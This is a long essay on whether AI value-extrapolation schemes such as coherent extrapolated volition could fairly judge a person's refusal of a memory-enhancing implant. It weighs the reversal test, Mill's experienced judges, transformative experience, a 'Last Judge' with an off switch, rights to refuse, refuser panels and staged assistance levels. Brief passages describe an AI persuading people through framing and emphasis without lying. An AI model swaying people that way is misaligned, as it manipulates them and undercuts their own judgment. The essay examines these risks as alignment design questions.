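Ruth can give better answers from her own reasons. Her memory is about as good as her husband's and her sister's, and moving far from theirs in either direction would make it harder to share a life with them. For that purpose, her present level is a local optimum because she made her friends among people with ordinary memories. Bostrom and Ord similarly concede that if someone is at the average level of well-being in her society, moving her up or down makes the society less equal. Ruth's answer would fail, though, if everyone she loves had an implant.

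She can want to stay within ordinary human limits without thinking that her memory is ideal. She might happily improve it with practice. She would refuse the drug that makes it worse because forgetfulness is a nuisance, even though a worse memory would still be an ordinary human one.

The test also has less force against Ruth because the implant would change her so much. In a footnote, Bostrom and Ord say that its verdict is less definite for very large changes, since a wide range of levels is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. Ruth could consistently believe that a little more memory would do her good and a lot more would do her harm. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise. Bostrom and Ord also apply it only to consequences and leave open whether other moral reasons count against enhancement. Ruth could accept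 that implants would do the world a lot of good and still not want one herself.

### The double reversal test

Some people answer the reversal test by pointing to risk or to the cost of changing, and Bostrom and Ord devised a second test for them. In it, a chemical that will cause mild brain damage gets into the water supply. Nobody can remove it, but a gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Surely people should use it. Many years later the chemical starts to disappear, and everyone starts to become more intelligent than people were before the accident. It would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this. But letting intelligence rise has the same result as enhancing people who were never poisoned, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that such an enhancement would be good too.

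Suppose a solvent at Ruth's workplace is slowly destroying her memory, and surgeons can fit an implant that adds exactly as much as the solvent takes away. She would probably accept it as a treatment. Ten years later, her body has cleared the solvent, and her memory begins to rise past the human range.

If Ruth could stop the rise only by poisoning herself, she might let it continue, but that would mainly show that she doesn't want to be poisoned. Suppose instead that the implant has a dial, and a technician can turn it down in five minutes. If she would leave the dial alone, she doesn't mind having a superhuman memory and objects only to taking steps to get one. Realizing this might surprise her and might make her reconsider her refusal. If she would ask the technician to turn it down, she passes the test, because she wants ordinary limits even when they are no longer the default.

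Bostrom and Ord also imagine a series of accidents and therapies, each of which leaves people a little more intelligent, and ask when anyone should have stopped. Ruth could say that she would turn the dial down every time. She can work this out in an afternoon, so she can use at least one check for bias without any enhancement.

### Good reasons to keep what one has

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that preferring something because it is the status quo can be fully rational. He draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that people have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even when something equally good or better could replace them. In the Bible, Job loses his children and later has ten more. However fine the new children are, Job has reason to wish he had kept the first ones. Ruth's life with her family is also a particular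 valuable thing, so she can have reason to keep it even if life with an implant would be somewhat better. Nebel says this reason only partly helps opponents of enhancement, because other reasons may outweigh it.

A designer who wants a neutral deliberator might remove Ruth's preference for the status quo from the model of her, or hide from the model which life is her own. Nebel objects that this assumes the preference is irrational without showing that it is. Giving the deliberator more information might not remove the preference, because experimenters have found it even in people who seemed to know as much about the alternatives as about the status quo.

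Cohen's principle also applies to the enhanced Ruth. Once she has spent twenty years with an implant, her friendships, projects and habits of mind are also valuable things that exist. She would have reason to keep them, just as the actual Ruth has reason to keep hers. The two could therefore still disagree even if a designer removed all bias from both.

Another objection is that the reversal test misplaces the burden of proof. People who want action on a threat such as global warming have to produce evidence that the threat is real, but under the reversal test, those who resist enhancement have to justify themselves. One critic compares this to creationists demanding absolute proof from evolutionary biologists. He also rejects the picture of a human being as a set of quantities to optimise one at a time. The comparison is harsh, because the test requires only an explanation and many kinds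 are acceptable. But the complaint about separate quantities fits Ruth's case, since she wants a better memory when she considers it alone but doesn't want the life that would come with it.

### Judges who have known both lives

If neither Ruth is neutral, a scheme might rely on a judge who has been in both positions. John Stuart Mill proposed such judges for comparing pleasures in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He held that one pleasure is more valuable than another if all or almost all of those who have experienced both prefer it. He thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that a fool who disagrees does so because he knows only his own side. An advocate of the implant could say the same of Ruth, who knows only ordinary memory, whereas a long-term user knows both.

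Mill required his judges not only to have had both experiences but also to be equally capable of appreciating and enjoying both. He needed the second condition because some people who know the higher pleasures give them up for lower ones. He said these people had lost the capacity for the higher kind, a capacity he compared to a tender plant that dies easily. Ruth can use this explanation against the advocate. If twenty years with an implant have left a user unable to enjoy a slow conversation with her sister, she no longer meets Mill's condition, even though she remembers enjoying them.

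People who had their implants removed could also serve as judges, and they might give different answers. But many of them would have asked for the removal because they were unhappy, just as many of those who kept their implants would have done so because they were happy. Researchers could reduce this problem by finding people who lost their implants for unrelated reasons, such as a manufacturer going bankrupt. Even these people would be comparing only pleasures, because Mill asked his judges to set aside any feeling of moral obligation. Ruth could learn from them which life people enjoy more, but not whether to give up her limits, if enjoyment was never why she kept them.

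L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices rule out this kind of comparison. An experience can teach a person something she could not have learned any other way, as tasting a durian does for someone who has never eaten one. It can also change what she cares about most. Paul's best-known example is a person who can choose to become a vampire. Her friends have all become vampires and love it, but they tell her that she can't understand what it is like while she is human. Their enthusiasm is poor evidence for her because they judge the life with a vampire's preferences. She also cannot work out how much she would value that life just by imagining it, and once she knows, it will be too late to decide. Paul thinks having a first child is a choice of this kind.

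The implant might be another. If so, the actual Ruth cannot fully assess it beforehand, and the enhanced Ruth can assess it only with preferences that the implant may have given her. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice can instead ask whether they want to discover the new life and the person they would become in it. Ruth can answer that question now, and her answer is no.

Some critics of Paul reply that people can choose sensibly without knowing what an experience is like. For instance, they can consult statistics on how satisfied other parents are and ask whether they resemble those parents. This reply also helps Ruth, because much of her refusal never depended on imagining the implant. She can know that she wants to stay within human limits without knowing what a superhuman memory feels like. Her ignorance alone does not favour either side, because what she cannot imagine might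 be as good as music was for the Australopithecus, or it might be a loss that she would later be unable to notice.

### The child who rejects puberty

Supporters of extrapolation can point to growing up as a familiar case in which a judge's values change. In an online discussion of CEV, one participant doubted that a seven-year-old would be wise to reject puberty. Puberty is a good example because it changes more than what the child knows. She may find kissing disgusting, and an adult cannot prove to her that it isn't. She will come to like it because her body and brain will change. Yet hardly anyone thinks adults are wrong to like it, or that the child's disgust should have settled the matter. Bostrom and Ord similarly say that growing up brings profound psychological changes and that we don't regard it as bad for children.

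Another participant replied that adulthood is well understood and that many people have experienced it, including the most powerful people in society. Extrapolation, they said, would lead to a state that nobody knows anything about, except possibly the AI. The supporter agreed that puberty is familiar while extrapolation is not, and that the analogy proves little, but said that reasoning from familiar cases to new ones still has some value.

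The reply works better against an extrapolated Ruth than against the implant. Ruth can meet long-term users, question their families and watch how they live, so she can partly know what life with an implant is like. Nobody can do this with a version of her that exists only in a model and has abilities no implant provides. Adulthood also took time to become familiar. After a century of implants, Ruth's great-granddaughter might sound more like the seven-year-old, at least to people who grew up with implants.

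Familiarity would not remove two differences between Ruth and a child who rejects puberty. Puberty happens unless someone prevents it, so the child is asking doctors to intervene, while Ruth is asking surgeons not to. Ruth has also developed the judgment that we normally require before letting a person make lasting decisions about her life, and the child has not yet done so. Enhanced people might want to set a higher requirement, but someone would first have to grant them that authority, and the analogy cannot establish that they have it.

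The sceptic in the discussion also asked what extrapolation is for, since an AI could stop Fred from killing Steve by consulting Steve's wish to live, without asking what a wiser Fred would want. Someone later answered that people's present wishes conflict, and that extrapolating them might make them consistent enough to satisfy together. That is a real use for extrapolation, but it gives little reason to extrapolate Ruth's refusal, which hardly conflicts with anyone else's wishes because other people can have implants while she goes without.

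### Three ways to choose the level

Since no level of assistance is plainly neutral, a scheme's designers need a way to choose one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined this problem for the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of her would value. Human values are mixed up with beliefs, habits and ways of thinking, so a designer cannot specify an improvement that leaves the values untouched. Carlsmith points out that if people's goals were written down in one part of their heads, designers could leave that part alone and improve everything else.

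Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, to show how strange an idealised self might be. Galaxy Joe's favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines in patterns that compute something he cannot explain. He says it is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create that world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may see something precious that Carlsmith can't, or he may have become an alien who happens to have started out as Carlsmith. Ruth would face the same doubt if a version of her with a galaxy-sized brain insisted on the implant.

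Carlsmith considers three ways to decide which idealised self counts.

Designers could set a standard without reference to the person's attitudes, choosing one that applies to everyone, such as full information. This is attractive because someone who knew everything would have nothing left to learn from the world. But only something like galaxy Joe could know everything, and it is unclear why such a being should speak for a person. Few people would consult a galaxy-brained version of a dog before deciding whether to put it down. The order in which someone learned things might also change her final views, and she could not settle a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake with facts alone. Designers who add requirements, such as a vivid imagination or a calm mood, are making value judgments of their own. In Ruth's case the standard is not neutral even at the outset, because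 no one could hold full information within ordinary human limits.

Designers could instead go by the person's actual attitudes and ask what kind of reflection she trusts. Ruth might name the trial results, a year in the library and long talks with her sister, and rule out extra neurons. Carlsmith sees three problems with this. People can be as torn about how to reflect as they are about anything else. It is also unclear why their preferences about reflection should overrule their other preferences. Most seriously, a person could no longer be wrong about how to reflect. Someone who refused to read any trial results, and wanted to refuse forever, would get a procedure that protected her mistake. Ruth is more open than that, but the same rule would apply to both of them.

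It is circular to judge reflection by a person's idealised attitudes, that is, by what kind of reflection she would trust if she had reflected better. This is like saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would select. Carlsmith argues that a test requiring only that a procedure produce someone who endorses it is too easy to satisfy, since a person brainwashed into loving paperclips might also endorse the brainwashing. There is also no obvious place to stop checking. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, someone can always ask why it was not a hundred copies, or a million years.

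Carlsmith allows that many procedures might converge on similar answers, in which case the choice between them would hardly matter. This could well happen with Ruth's belief about danger, since nearly any procedure would include the trial results. It is less likely with her attachment to limits, because some procedures would take the deliberator beyond those limits and others would not.

### Refusing to be represented

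Carlsmith's second option becomes more pressing if Ruth refuses the implant and also refuses to let an enhanced version of herself decide on her behalf. The latter is a second-order refusal because it concerns who should judge her choice about the implant.

A person can refuse the implant or the representative without refusing both. She might, for example, accept the implant but refuse the representative because she wants to do her own thinking with her new memory. So designers should ask Ruth about the representative separately.

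CEV's clause about extrapolating people as they wish allows for such a refusal because Yudkowsky put the clause early in the order of evaluation. The AI would decide which desires to count before it asked what kind of AI a person's extrapolated volition wants. If it considered Ruth's question early enough, it would learn before creating an enhanced representative that she does not want one.

The timing is less favourable for people who object to a soulless machine predicting them. The AI first learns to predict people and then predicts their objection. Ruth might tolerate this, since she minds an enhanced self having authority over her more than she minds a machine guessing what she will say. But if someone objects to the prediction itself, the AI will already have predicted her by the time it discovers her objection.

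A second-order refusal can also be mistaken. If Ruth refuses a representative because she believes that the simulation would suffer, her refusal rests partly on a question of fact, which an AI could discuss with her. But if she refuses because she thinks that decisions about her own body belong to her, however well someone else might make them, it is hard to see what information would correct that. If the designers ask an enhanced Ruth whether the second-order refusal is sound, they rely on a judge whose authority Ruth has rejected.

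### Climbing from the current self

Yudkowsky addressed the circularity when a questioner about CEV suggested that a rare person or group might have a better vision than the majority, perhaps one that most people would share if they were wise enough. He asked how an AI could know what "wiser" means except by starting from people's own judgment of wisdom. It makes no sense, he wrote, to ask what definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier. But an AI can start with the definition of wisdom a person would choose if she knew more and thought faster, then move to the definition that wiser person would choose, and so on, while keeping track of how far it has come. The process has to start from the person's current self, because the volition it is meant to work out cannot guide it from the outset.

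Evaluation can proceed in steps, but it cannot start by assuming its result, which rules out the circular version of Carlsmith's third option. The steps may end at a judge who endorses herself, as long as the scheme did not assume her authority. It is not yet clear whether the steps always end at the same judge.

A small example shows that they may not. Suppose there are three levels of assistance, and the scheme asks Ruth at each level which level should decide about her refusal:

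| Level | Ruth's assistance | Level she wants to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None beyond what she has now | 0 |
| 1 | A year of study with an AI adviser | 2 |
| 2 | Extra neurons | 2 |

Let f(n) be the level Ruth chooses when she is at level n. Here f(0) = 0, f(1) = 2 and f(2) = 2. Level n is stable if f(n) = n, meaning that Ruth would leave the decision at that level. Levels 0 and 2 are stable. Suppose Ruth upholds her refusal at level 0 and overturns it at level 2. Then the refusal stands if the scheme starts at level 0, where it stays, but Ruth overturns it if the scheme starts at level 1, because the scheme then moves to level 2 and stays there.

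The Ruth at level 1 passes on the decision about the implant without making it herself, yet the result depends on whether the scheme begins with her. This is a problem for Ruth because she has no objection to a year of study. She might welcome it as a way to understand her own reasons, without realising that the designers would treat her view at the end as permission to consult someone with extra neurons. If they told her beforehand, she could accept the study and still refuse to let it decide who judges her.

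Yudkowsky's rule, taken strictly, would start from the current Ruth and leave the decision with her. But under CEV's formula, people already know more and think faster before they answer any question, so in practice it would begin above level 0. He recognised that the starting point could matter, and wrote that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different self-consistent endpoints or might all converge. An AI could check whether one of the possible endpoints stood out as best. If several remained, each the best by its own standard, he was content with any of them as long as people ended up in a nice place to live. That may be sensible for humanity as a whole, since the outcomes might all be pleasant, but it would not reassure Ruth, because her outcomes differ in whether she has an implant.

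If Ruth at level 0 instead chose level 1, for instance because she wanted to study before deciding, every starting point would lead to level 2, and she would have authorised the first step herself. If she chose level 0, and Ruth at level 2 also wanted the ordinary Ruth to decide, every starting point would lead back to level 0. That would strongly support leaving the decision with the ordinary Ruth, because even her most capable version would have declined to make it.

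Three levels allow 27 patterns of answers, and in only 9 of them does every starting point lead to the same stable level. In 8 there is no stable level. This happens, for example, when a person at level 0 defers to level 1, at level 1 defers to level 0, and at level 2 defers to either. These counts don't show how often each pattern would occur in real people, which no one has measured. People may well converge more often than chance would suggest, particularly on questions of fact. But a designer cannot assume that repeated steps will always settle, or that they will settle in the same place from every starting point.

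The example also doesn't show that level 0 is right. The person who refuses to read the trial results would also choose herself at level 0, and her stability would come from ignorance. If Ruth chooses herself only because she thinks enhanced people lie, evidence about their honesty could give her a reason, by her own standards, to begin at level 1. But the designers have no such reason to offer her if she wants to make decisions about her brain herself.

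Someone reflecting at either stable level would endorse that level, so an argument for starting at one of them has to appeal to something else. Defenders of level 2 can appeal to its better record on questions that someone can check, but nobody can check whether keeping ordinary limits is the right choice. Ruth can say that she is the one who would have to live with the implant. She would then be claiming the right to decide, which she could do even if she conceded that the enhanced Ruth usually judges better. That right would cover her own brain, but it would not entitle her to decide alone on questions that affect everyone.

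## Could a scheme be built that does not prejudge the refusal?

Ruth can claim the right to decide about her own brain, but the claim protects her only if designers build the scheme to respect it. They could try at least six designs. Each has to deal with at least one of three charges against an enhanced judge: that nobody gave the judge authority, that enhancement removed the values behind the refusal, and that the judge's verdict is weak evidence.

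### Limit the help to facts and time

Designers could give the deliberator information and time to think without enhancing her mind. A reader of Arbital's article on CEV suggested a similar limit, under which the better version of a person would have only the knowledge and skills that the actual person could acquire with enough time and resources. The reader was answering Sobel's worry that a perfected adviser might think an ordinary life not worth living. An adviser with these limits would see the ordinary person as misinformed rather than disabled.

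This answers most of the value-change charge, because a deliberator who has an ordinary memory can still value living with it. It also weakens the authority charge, since Ruth would happily spend a year in a library and has little reason to disown the person she would be afterwards.

The limit needs a number, however, because "enough time" could mean a thousand years of study. Designers would have to stop at what Ruth could actually live through. They would also have to choose which facts she learns, since nobody can learn them all. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that theories of corrected preferences cannot define "full information" without borrowing judgments about human flourishing from elsewhere. Even without adding neurons to Ruth's brain, a designer could change her answer by giving her memoirs by contented implant users and none by people who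 had their implants removed.

The main drawback of this design is that Ruth's attachment to ordinary limits might rest on an error that only a much better mind could find, and the design would never reveal it.

### Let her hear the verdict and reject it

A scheme could instead use any amount of help, including extra neurons, but not act on a verdict against the refusal until Ruth, without that help, had heard the reasons and agreed. This is Yudkowsky's rule for friends, applied to an AI. He compared anyone who breaks it to a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests, though he accepted exceptions, such as parents and children.

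The authority charge then does not apply, because the enhanced Ruth only advises. The evidence charge also matters less, since Ruth can weigh the argument itself and does not have to guess how reliable its author is.

The rule also protects stubborn people. Yudkowsky described a version of Fred who won't consider that the diamond might be in box B, won't discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty. This Fred could reject any explanation. Yudkowsky objects to a genie that warns Fred and then obeys him. His objection is strong when the wish is deadly, but much weaker in the case of Ruth, whose refusal leaves her as healthy as she was.

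A more serious weakness is that an explanation can persuade without being right, as the experiments with AI persuaders showed. Even under the ban on deception that Kazeev and Phan propose, an AI could choose the framing, emphasis and order of its information, as an honest clinician can, and so change Ruth's view a great deal without saying anything false. Designers could wait most of a year before counting her agreement, by which time much of a conversation's influence should have faded. But they could do nothing about an enhanced judge's verdict that was too complicated to explain. Ruth's refusal would stand, and any insight behind the verdict would be lost, as if the scheme had never consulted the judge.

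### Give "no" more weight than "yes"

In the 2004 text on CEV, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should be slow to act on a "yes" from people's distant future selves and listen carefully for a "no". He gave the example of an 80% chance that those selves would value cheesecake hugely, for reasons nobody today can comprehend. He wrote that this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

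He gave no formula, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose each step away from the present self halves the force of a "yes" and reduces the force of a "no" by a tenth. After five steps, a "yes" keeps 0.5^5, or about 3%, of its force, and a "no" keeps 0.9^5, or about 59%. A distant Ruth who urged the implant for incomprehensible reasons would have almost no influence, while one who warned against it would still have considerable influence. This partly answers the evidence charge, because it discounts the judge's advice in the direction she is most likely to be biased.

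But the rule gives extra weight to the distant self's "no", not to the present Ruth's refusal. A distant Ruth could say, "Stop! You will regret refusing." This is advice to accept the implant, but the rule would count it as a "no". To prevent that, designers would have to count only warnings against doing something to Ruth as a "no", not warnings against leaving her alone.

Yudkowsky soon doubted that the weighting rule belonged in the AI's starting design. He argued that if large changes to the rules required compromise, people could hardly ever remove that requirement, because removing it would also require compromise. He thought the starting design should not include steps that could not be undone. He therefore moved the weighting rule to a list of optional rules for a pleasant future world, and allowed it back into the starting design only if it did not obstruct better rules later.

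Yudkowsky also considered a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome and answer 1 to proceed or 0 to stop, but could not amend anything. He wrote of the programmers' own powers, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Arbital suggests seating the judge, a volunteer, in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn only the answer and can't use what the judge saw to adjust the program. Otherwise they might rewrite it to suit their own values, as ancient Greeks might have done if they had seen an outcome without glorious deaths in battle.

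The judge needs tolerance because even a good future would be shocking. Yudkowsky imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800, when even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. But a tolerant judge gives Ruth little protection, because the judge has only one bit of influence: to approve or stop the whole outcome. If the outcome ended disease and war but also imposed implants on the last few thousand refusers, the judge could prevent the implants only by giving up everything else. Yudkowsky would have let the programmers try about three definitions of what to extrapolate, which gives them log2(3), or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future, still far too little to correct one provision.

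The protection is weaker if the judge is an extrapolated person. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* examines a seemingly harmless requirement that whoever comes out of an extrapolation must approve of the procedure. Its example is Dave, a possible result of extrapolation who approves of a procedure only if it produces him. The requirement strongly favours minds like his. If every reasonable version of an ordinary man called Steve would reject a procedure with that bias, the requirement excludes them all, and Dave may end up representing Steve. Steve doesn't object because he doesn't understand the problem, and Dave approves because the procedure produced him.

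Something similar could happen to Ruth. If designers accept only an enhanced Ruth who is glad of her enhancement, they discard every enhanced Ruth who wishes she had stayed as she was, and these versions of her are the most likely to uphold the refusal. An unenhanced judge avoids this problem. The same post expresses doubt that any unextrapolated person understands extrapolation well enough for her approval to mean much, but a judge who can't follow the procedure could still recognise compulsory implants in the outcome.

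### Put the refusal out of the scheme's reach

Designers could also include a right that bars the AI, whatever the verdict, from enhancing a competent adult who refuses or pressuring her to accept. Ruth could waive this right whenever she liked. In the cases it covers, the right fully answers the authority charge and makes the other two charges moot, because nothing done to Ruth depends on the verdict. It would also protect refusals based on false beliefs, unless the people refusing chose to listen to the evidence.

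A questioner named Christian Rovner asked Yudkowsky why CEV contained no such rights, because he was uncomfortable that an extrapolated majority could coerce a minority. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn what counts as an inalienable right only by asking the people who believe in it, and that if most extrapolated people did not share the belief, the majority might win. He added that programmers who prevented this by writing in a bill of rights would be taking over the world. When Rovner said that libertarianism means not imposing one's will on others, Yudkowsky urged him to go further and not impose libertarianism on humankind.

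He did not claim to have refuted Rovner. He had once been a libertarian who ruled out even the smallest touch without consent, but he had become unsure. If libertarianism was correct, he wrote, he was wrong to design a system that allowed coercion, and his caution did not change that. He guessed that whatever replaced CEV would contain a bill of rights, and that people would then say the rights should never have been open to a vote. But he expected that he would get at least three rights wrong if he wrote a list of ten himself.

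Yudkowsky's argument from one-way steps is strong against permanently dividing the world into individual domains, the alternative he had in mind, but weaker against a narrow right to refuse enhancement. People could still decide everything else together, and designers could let the right lapse after fifty years unless people, as they were at that time, voted to renew it. Letting the verdict override refusals also carries one-way risks, because surgeons may be unable to reverse an implant that the verdict imposed. Yudkowsky could answer that every programmer has one exception that seems obviously safe, and that programmers end up with a list of three wrong rights by adding such exceptions. Anyone who adds a right to refuse has to accept that it might be one of those wrong rights.

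Cederborg, who also wrote the post about the Last Judge, defends a more general protection in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. He criticizes a version of CEV in which extrapolated delegates bargain over the outcome, starting from a baseline where each has a small chance of becoming dictator. Arbital concedes the flaw in a note added in 2023. If 1% of people truly wanted to create a hell for everyone else, and hell were 100 times as bad as heaven is good, they could demand the whole future in return for not creating it.

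Cederborg concludes that each person needs meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. He calls this necessary but far from sufficient, and says it is not special treatment because everyone can have it without contradiction. In one version of the rule, from the discussion of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, the AI counts a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for his well-being or Steve would approve of counting it.

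His examples concern cruelty, not enhancement, so applying the rule to Ruth is an inference. The rule would exclude colleagues who want her enhanced so that she stops slowing them down. It would include a brother-in-law who sincerely wants her to have a better memory for her own good, and well-wishers like him might be the main source of pressure on refusers. To protect her, designers would have to drop the well-being clause when a decision concerns a person's own mind. They would also have to read "would approve" as referring to Ruth as she is, because otherwise an enhanced judge would again decide for her.

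The limits that Kazeev and Phan propose for AI are similar in that even extrapolated wishes may not override them. Kazeev and Phan do not discuss enhancement either, but their lawfulness requirement seems to bar an AI from helping a clinic evade a law on consent. But their limits include no right to refuse, so if a parliament made implants compulsory, Ruth would have to rely on their remark that an AI need not carry out every lawful request.

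Even a secure right cannot settle whether schools may require implants, or how much public money should go to people who have them.

### Give refusers seats of their own

For shared questions like these, designers could use a panel of unassisted people alongside the amplified process, and let a verdict take effect only if both agreed. Arbital describes a similar process, in which an AI extrapolates everyone on Earth, then extrapolates the project's contributors and gives them a single vote for or against the result. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people that would act with no concern for others, and shuts down if that fails too. But the contributors who check the result are also extrapolated, and they are weighted by what they contributed, so Ruth would have no vote. An unassisted panel would have to replace them.

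An invented example shows what the panel could add. Take the most biased of the enhanced judges considered earlier, who overturned 95 of 100 mistaken refusals and 90 of 100 sound ones. Suppose the panel would overturn 60 of the mistaken refusals and 10 of the sound ones, and that its errors are independent of the judge's. They would agree to overturn about 57 mistaken refusals and 9 sound ones, so the chance that a refusal they overturned really was mistaken is

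57 / (57 + 9) ≈ 86%.

That is far better than the 51% the judge reaches alone. But the panel alone would reach 60 / (60 + 10), or 86%, so the biased judge adds almost nothing. With a better judge, who overturned only 20 of the sound refusals, the panel and judge together would reach about 97%. With either judge, 43 of the 100 mistaken refusals would remain.

These figures assume independence, which would not last if the enhanced side spent a week persuading the panel. The panel should record its view before it hears the verdict, and again afterwards. The panel also only partly answers the authority charge, because Ruth may not have chosen its members. Representatives elected by refusers would be closer to her, but most of their voters might be refusing because they fear surgery. Once the operation became safe, these representatives could drop the cause, leaving nobody to speak for people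 who value ordinary limits. Someone would also have to decide how many seats refusers get, and giving half the seats to 5% of the population would look like prejudging the question the other way.

A pluralist scheme avoids some of this by not requiring one answer for everyone. Laukkonen and colleagues want many legitimate centres of oversight, and AI that communities can adapt to their own ideas of a good life. They don't discuss refusers, but under their scheme a town that rejected implants could presumably have its own AI and overseers without having to win a worldwide vote. This would suit Ruth's attachment to limits, though it would do less for her wish for a shared life if her sister preferred to live elsewhere.

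### Keep the question open

A scheme might not have to judge Ruth's refusal for a long time. Yudkowsky's one piece of advice for humanity after the arrival of superintelligence was "Take it sloooow", and he hoped CEV would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". He guessed that people would want it to provide emergency first aid and leave their futures to them. An AI can stop a war without first deciding who should have a better memory. If an extrapolation became too chaotic, he wanted the young AI to leave the problem pending instead of guessing, and to call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down safely.

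Delay does not directly answer any of the charges, but it limits the harm if one of them is right, and it gives researchers time to find out whether people with implants drift away from their families. Still, delay is not neutral. If the operation works only on people under sixty, a long enough delay amounts to a refusal. The ordinary life Ruth wants to keep could also disappear while she waits, if employers and friends come to rely on abilities she lacks.

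A reversible trial would produce evidence sooner. Surgeons could fit a removable device for three months, take it out, and ask Ruth for her decision a month later. She would then decide with her ordinary memory, but with some experience of the alternative. The trial agreement must specify beforehand who decides whether the device comes out. If Ruth begs the surgeons to leave it in, they will have to choose between what she agreed to before the trial and what she wants now.

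Ruth's behaviour would not settle what she values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* notes that behaviour is only incomplete evidence of people's underlying intentions or values. Ruth might keep the device because she dreads a second operation. And for someone who wants to live her whole life within ordinary limits, the trial is irreversible, because removing the device would not undo the three months she spent with it. If she is not free to refuse the trial too, the scheme has already overridden her.

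### Repeat the question with more help each time

Whichever design they choose, designers can check how much the verdict depends on assistance by putting the same question to the same people at rising levels of help and publishing the answer at each level. Yudkowsky allowed something similar when he said that CEV might vary how far it extrapolates, and try two orders of evaluation, until people's wishes cohered. But he wanted coherence to be the only criterion for the search, and a level at which everyone had lost the same attachment would count as coherent. Publishing the answers from every level would show where in the series people lost that attachment.

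The table shows how many refusals persist in two invented series, each starting with 100 people who have refused an implant.

| Help | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|
| A week with the trial results | 90 | 90 |
| A year of study with an AI adviser | 80 | 85 |
| Extra neurons, with reasoning that unaided people can no longer follow | 75 | 30 |

In series A, 25 people change their minds, 20 of them at levels where an unaided person could check the reasons. Of the 80 who still refuse after a year of study, only 5, or about 6%, change their minds with the extra neurons. The verdict is nearly the same whether the scheme stops at a year of study or goes on to enhancement, so a dispute about the enhanced judge's authority would matter little for most of these people.

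In series B, the year of study overturns 5 of 90 refusals, again about 6%, and the extra neurons then overturn 55 of 85, or 65%. Nearly all the case against these refusals comes from the one level where the refusers cannot check it, which is also where people may have stopped caring about ordinary limits. Reporting only the scheme's final figure, that 70% of refusals were mistaken, would hide this.

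The drop does not prove distortion, because a real discovery could produce the same pattern. Amateur chess players might prefer a certain move after a week of study and still prefer it after a year, until a program searched forty moves ahead and refuted it. They would change their minds at exactly the point where they could no longer follow the analysis, and they would be right to do so. A chess program's judgment can be tested by whether it wins games, but there is no such test for judgments about the value of ordinary limits, so designers would need less direct evidence.

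Researchers could add levels between the year of study and the extra neurons, since the drop might reflect only the size of the step. They could also vary one thing at a time, giving some deliberators a better memory and others only more speed. If most of the 55 had refused for fear of surgery, the trial results should already have changed their minds, and a late reversal would need explaining. Researchers could also run the series on people who accepted implants. If half of them also reversed their decision after receiving extra neurons, the treatment would be unsettling people in general rather than revealing a truth about refusal.

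The most useful step would be for designers to ask the enhanced deliberators to explain their reasons as well as they can, then give that explanation to people at the level of a year's study. If most of the 55 then changed their minds, the reasoning was only hard to discover. If hardly any did, the designers would still not know whether the argument was too difficult for the 55 to follow or was convincing only to people whose values had already changed.

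Edelman and colleagues propose examining the values themselves. They want AI systems to represent values with their justifications, in "thick models of value", to distinguish changes a person would endorse on reflection from drift or manipulation. A person may see one value as an improvement on another because it corrects an error or omission, or because it is more comprehensive. Respect for the listener, for example, can explain when honesty should come before tact. The paper does not apply this to enhancement, but it suggests asking in series B whether an enhanced Ruth can name something her attachment to limits overlooked. If she can, and the actual Ruth recognises the omission, the change looks like learning. If she can report only that limits no longer matter to her, it looks like drift. Edelman and colleagues describe such models as still mostly theoretical, and the method works only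 when the actual Ruth can understand the answer.

A flat series has limits too. Refusals might persist at every level because each deliberator inherited the same bias, or because the designers' most powerful help was not very powerful. The series also cannot show where to stop, since *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that no extrapolation distance is objectively correct and that many of the risks grow with distance. With series B, designers can leave the 85 refusals in force while they investigate. Surgeons can still fit an implant later if the reasons turn out to be good, but they may not be able to undo one they fitted too soon.
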